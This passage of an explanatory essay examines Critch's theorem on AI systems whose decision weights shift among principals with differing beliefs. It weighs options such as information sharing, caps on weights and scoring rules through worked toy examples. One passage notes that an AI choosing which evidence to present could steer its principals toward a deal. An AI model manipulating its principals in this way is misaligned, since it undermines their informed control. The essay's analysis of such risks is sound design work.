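Both tests can block a deal that everyone involved wants. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their test is paternalistic. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, the finance economist Duffie (2014) asks why society should ever stop two investors from betting with each other if both know that only their beliefs differ and nobody else bears any cost. He also doubts that regulators could tell such bets from hedging, which reduces a risk the trader already faces. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) adds that checking traders' motives would slow trading and could leave them with more risk.

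Forbidding bets also faces a formal objection. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs, never objects to several unrelated trades of that kind just because they take place side by side, and never objects to one of two unrelated trades after accepting the pair. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade. An AI's contract may bundle many unrelated clauses, so a designer who wants to forbid bets could face the same difficulty.

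Gilboa and colleagues reply that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. They also find the case for restrictions strongest where an institution manages other people's money. A couple may bet their own cake, but two states that bet control of an AI are doing so on behalf of citizens who may share neither government's confidence.

Duffie also assumes that the disagreement is settled, since his investors have common knowledge of why they are trading. Alice and Bob, with their two tips, lack that common knowledge. Holding them to the bet would overrule the judgement they reach an hour later, so respecting their judgement is a reason to let them talk first. If they still want the bet after talking, Duffie's objection applies in full.

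The tests may also be too strict for people who don't think in exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that requiring one shared probability distribution may be too restrictive for them.

### The options and their support

A designer who wants more than a ban on bets has several options. Few of them have much behind them yet:

| Option | What it needs | Where it fails | Support |
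|---|---|---|---|
| Share information before signing | Honesty, and a common prior or decisive evidence | Delay; people discount each other's evidence | Proved for ideal reasoners; tested on people, with partial success |
| Trade weight for information | A way to value evidence unseen | Pays for a passing advantage with lasting control | Proposed |
| Find a stable pair of beliefs | A rule from each party for responding to the other | Several solutions, or none that is right | Proposed |
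| Let the AI share its evidence first | Permission to disclose | The AI can steer the parties by what it selects | Proposed; parts of it tested |
| Delay or cap shifts of control | Agreed limits | Gives up gains from settled disagreements | Proposed |
| Let the parties reopen the weights | Rules on when and why | Losers can undo fair bets | Proposed |
| Pay for accurate forecasts | Outcomes that everyone can check | Doesn't reach withheld evidence | Proved for honest reporting when nothing else is at stake |

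### Sharing information before signing

Alice and Bob need only two messages to reach the same belief. Alice says 90%, and Bob then moves to 50% and tells her. If his tip had been "red", he would have said almost 99%, so she can infer that it was "green" and moves to 50% too. The results on conversation between parties with a common prior guarantee something similar in general, if everybody is honest.

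Real people may still disagree after sharing their evidence, because they tend to discount evidence that somebody else found. If Alice and Bob show each other their tips but each counts the other's at half strength, they end at 75% and 25%. The bet is then worth 22.5 to each, so both would still sign it. A bet may therefore be a mistake even if both parties still want it after full disclosure.

Delay also has drawbacks. Talking first saves Alice and Bob 5 each if their beliefs differ because of the tips, and nothing if they differ because of their priors. Talking first is an easy choice if the cake can wait. It is a harder choice for two states that might otherwise race to build their own AI systems, which is the danger that worried Critch.

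### Trading control for knowledge

Critch suggests that if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might accept a smaller weight in the machine's decisions in exchange for that information. He calls this *information trade* and says that an efficient procedure for it would complement his theorem.

A simple example shows what such a trade could be worth. Suppose that each company's weight is its share of the AI's time. The first company gets 100 if the AI spends all its time on that company's systems and guards the right weak point, proportionately less if it spends less time, and nothing if it guards the wrong one. The company has half the AI's time and thinks there is a 70% chance that passwords are the right thing to guard, so it expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. If the second company's evidence would settle the question, the first would expect 100 times whatever share it kept. It should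 then accept any share above 35%, so it could give up nearly 15 percentage points in exchange for the evidence.

The first company can't tell what the evidence is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has no reason to give anything in return. An AI that both companies trust might solve this problem by reading the evidence first and making the trade only if the evidence would change the first company's decision. Giving up weight in exchange for evidence is also a problem because evidence about the next attack is soon out of date, whereas the loss of weight may last as long as the AI does. Paying in money would avoid this. Critch told Filan that he hoped for mechanisms that would leave all the institutions governing an AI equally informed, with perhaps a small benefit for whichever had known more at first.

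Critch's other suggestion is to have each party state its posterior as a function of the other's, and then look for a *fixed point*, a pair of posteriors that neither party would then change. Suppose the first company averages its own 70% with whatever the second says, and the second averages its own 20% with whatever the first says. The only fixed point is about 53% and 37%. If they stated less cautious rules, there could be several fixed points, and Critch says this raises many questions.

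The example of the two tips shows how badly this can fail. Alice would naturally treat Bob's figure as a summary of his evidence and add her own by multiplying his odds by nine. Bob would likewise divide her odds by nine. If each applies their rule once, to the other's original figure, both reach the correct answer of 50%. But a stable pair of figures has to satisfy both rules at the same time, and infinitely many pairs do, including 90% for Alice and 50% for Bob, 75% and 25%, and 50% and 10%. The correct pair, 50% and 50%, isn't among them.

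The rules fail because Bob's settled figure already includes Alice's evidence, and she counts it again when she adds her own. A workable version would have to track which evidence each figure includes, and at that point the parties might as well exchange the evidence.

### Letting the AI share what it knows

Critch's looser condition for his theorem was a disagreement that the machine can't mediate, so a designer could start by having the machine try. Suppose an existing robot has its own tip that the cake is red, also with a 90% chance of being right, and shares it with Alice and Bob before they sign. Alice's probability of red rises to almost 99% and Bob's to 50%. Bob now values the bet at 15 and turns it down, although neither party has disclosed anything to the other. If the robot shared the tip only after they had signed, Bob would just learn that he had probably made a bad bet.

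The AI should tell everybody at once, because a principal who hears early can use the news to bargain. It also needs permission, which may be hard to get if its evidence comes from one company's files. In that case it could still tell both companies that combining their evidence would change their forecasts. In the urn example, this hint alone would make Alice and Bob ask each other what they had drawn.

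Shared evidence won't help parties who read the same reports in opposite ways, and an AI that chooses which evidence to present can push its principals towards a particular deal. Publishing everything it is free to disclose, in a fixed order, would limit that influence. In tests with AI agents, recalibrating the probabilities that agents sent each other greatly improved their joint decisions, which gives some support to one part of the idea. But those agents shared a single goal, unlike Alice and Bob.

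### Delaying and capping shifts of control

The AI could also start work while the parties are still talking, and delay shifts of control until after a trial period. Suppose the robot halves the first cake without acting on the disagreement. If Alice and Bob's gap comes from their tips, this leaves each of them 5 better off. If it comes from different priors, each is 7 worse off by their own beliefs, since they give up a bet worth 27 for a half worth 20. For a single cake, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the gap comes from tips is above 7/12, or about 58%. For a robot that will divide thousands of cakes, the possible loss on one trial cake is very small compared with the loss from handing all the rest to the wrong person.

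A cap on the weights can mislead people about how much it protects them, though it seems simpler. Suppose the contract guarantees each person at least a quarter of the total weight. After a red cake, the cap holds Alice's weight at 75% instead of 90%. But the robot gives her the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's, so he still gets nothing. If the guarantee is above a third, the robot always halves the cake and the bet disappears. To give Bob a modest but reliable slice, the contract would have to guarantee him an amount of cake, because no guarantee on the weights can do so.

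A cap also changes how the robot responds to a long record. Without one, three red cakes raise the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's to 729 to 1, and a green one lowers it only to 81 to 1. With a minimum weight of a quarter, the ratio stops at 3 to 1, and a single green cake changes it to 1 to 3. Bob then gets the whole cake, although Alice's colour came up three times out of four. The cap makes it easy for a party to regain lost control, but it also lets the latest observation decide almost everything.

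Under the theorem, a principal who gives an event zero probability permanently loses all weight in the AI's decisions if that event happens. A designer could prevent this by requiring every forecast to give each possible observation at least a 1% chance. A single surprise could then cut a principal's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 100, and more accurate forecasts later could restore it.

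### Reopening the weights

If Alice and Bob tell each other what they know after signing but before the robot sees the cake, both want to cancel the bet. A clause that lets them change the contract by mutual consent is enough to allow this, and it harms nobody. Once the robot has seen that the cake is red, Alice is about to receive a cake worth 30 and has no reason to agree to cancel.

Giving Bob the right to insist on a change doesn't solve this. If the loser can always have the cake halved, both get 20 whatever its colour, so someone with a settled disagreement would gain nothing from signing. Even a right to reopen that only sometimes succeeded would make the bet worth less. If the loser succeeded half the time, Alice would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 instead of 27.

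Resetting the weights only for future cakes would still take away most of Alice's winnings, because most of what she won with the first cake was control over the later ones. The designer could instead state from the beginning that each bet covers one cake and that the weights return to equal the next day. Bob could then lose one cake through a bad tip, but not all of them.

A contract could also distinguish between reasons for reopening. Proof that the other side withheld relevant evidence at signing might be enough, but losing would not. The AI could keep a sealed, dated copy of each party's files to help establish what was withheld. Such a clause would leave parties with less to gain from withholding evidence, though it wouldn't help Alice and Bob if neither had thought to ask about the other's tip.

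### What happens when accurate beliefs earn control

All these options depend on what the parties choose to reveal, and a party that can win control by being right has reasons to reveal little. Suppose Alice baked the cake and knows that it is red. If she tells Bob, he agrees, the robot halves the cake, and she gets 20. If she hides what she knows and says 90%, Bob accepts the bet and she gets 30. Filan suggested that an AI that rewarded knowledge would encourage something like insider trading or fooling others, and Critch agreed.

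Critch lists other ways to cheat. A party may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal, so that the other side offers it a larger weight. It may also misstate its beliefs so that it seems to have more at stake in the machine's decisions than it does.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of paying for forecasts so that a forecaster who cares only about the payment does best by reporting honestly. One such rule deducts the square of the error. If Alice thinks an event is 90% likely but reports another figure, her expected deduction rises by the square of the difference.

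Such payments can deter a false forecast if they are large enough. With equal starting weights and an honest Bob, Alice gains 2 by understating her confidence, because the robot then halves a green cake instead of giving it all to Bob. She only needs to report just below 55%. That report increases her expected squared error by 0.35², or about 0.12, so the rule has to charge her about 16 per unit of squared error to remove the gain, which is more than half the value of a whole cake. Where the prize is control of a powerful AI, even the largest payment the parties can afford may be too small.

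Withholding evidence is much harder to deter. If Alice knows that the cake is red but says 90%, her squared error is only 0.01 and she gains 10 by the deception. The charge would have to be 1,000 per unit of squared error to cancel that gain. Scoring rules penalise a forecast by its distance from what the forecaster believes, so a small misstatement draws a small penalty even when it conceals a decisive fact.

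A scoring rule also cannot show that beliefs have stopped changing. Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% are honest reports before they compare notes, and the rule pays them for those reports even though their beliefs may change afterwards. The payments require an outcome that everyone can check. If the companies refuse the AI a power and never see how it would have used it, there may be no such outcome.

A designer could separate the two rewards by fixing the weights and paying money for good forecasts, so that nobody gains control by being right. But if the AI acts on a pooled forecast, a company that wants it to guard passwords would still have a reason to overstate the danger to them. The payments would have to outweigh that incentive and also be large enough to make investigation worthwhile. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that people have too little reason to gather costly information if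 others can learn it from them for free, and that the hope of winning bets can motivate them to gather it. The second company's engineers, for example, may not look for a flaw in the software if they expect no reward for finding one.
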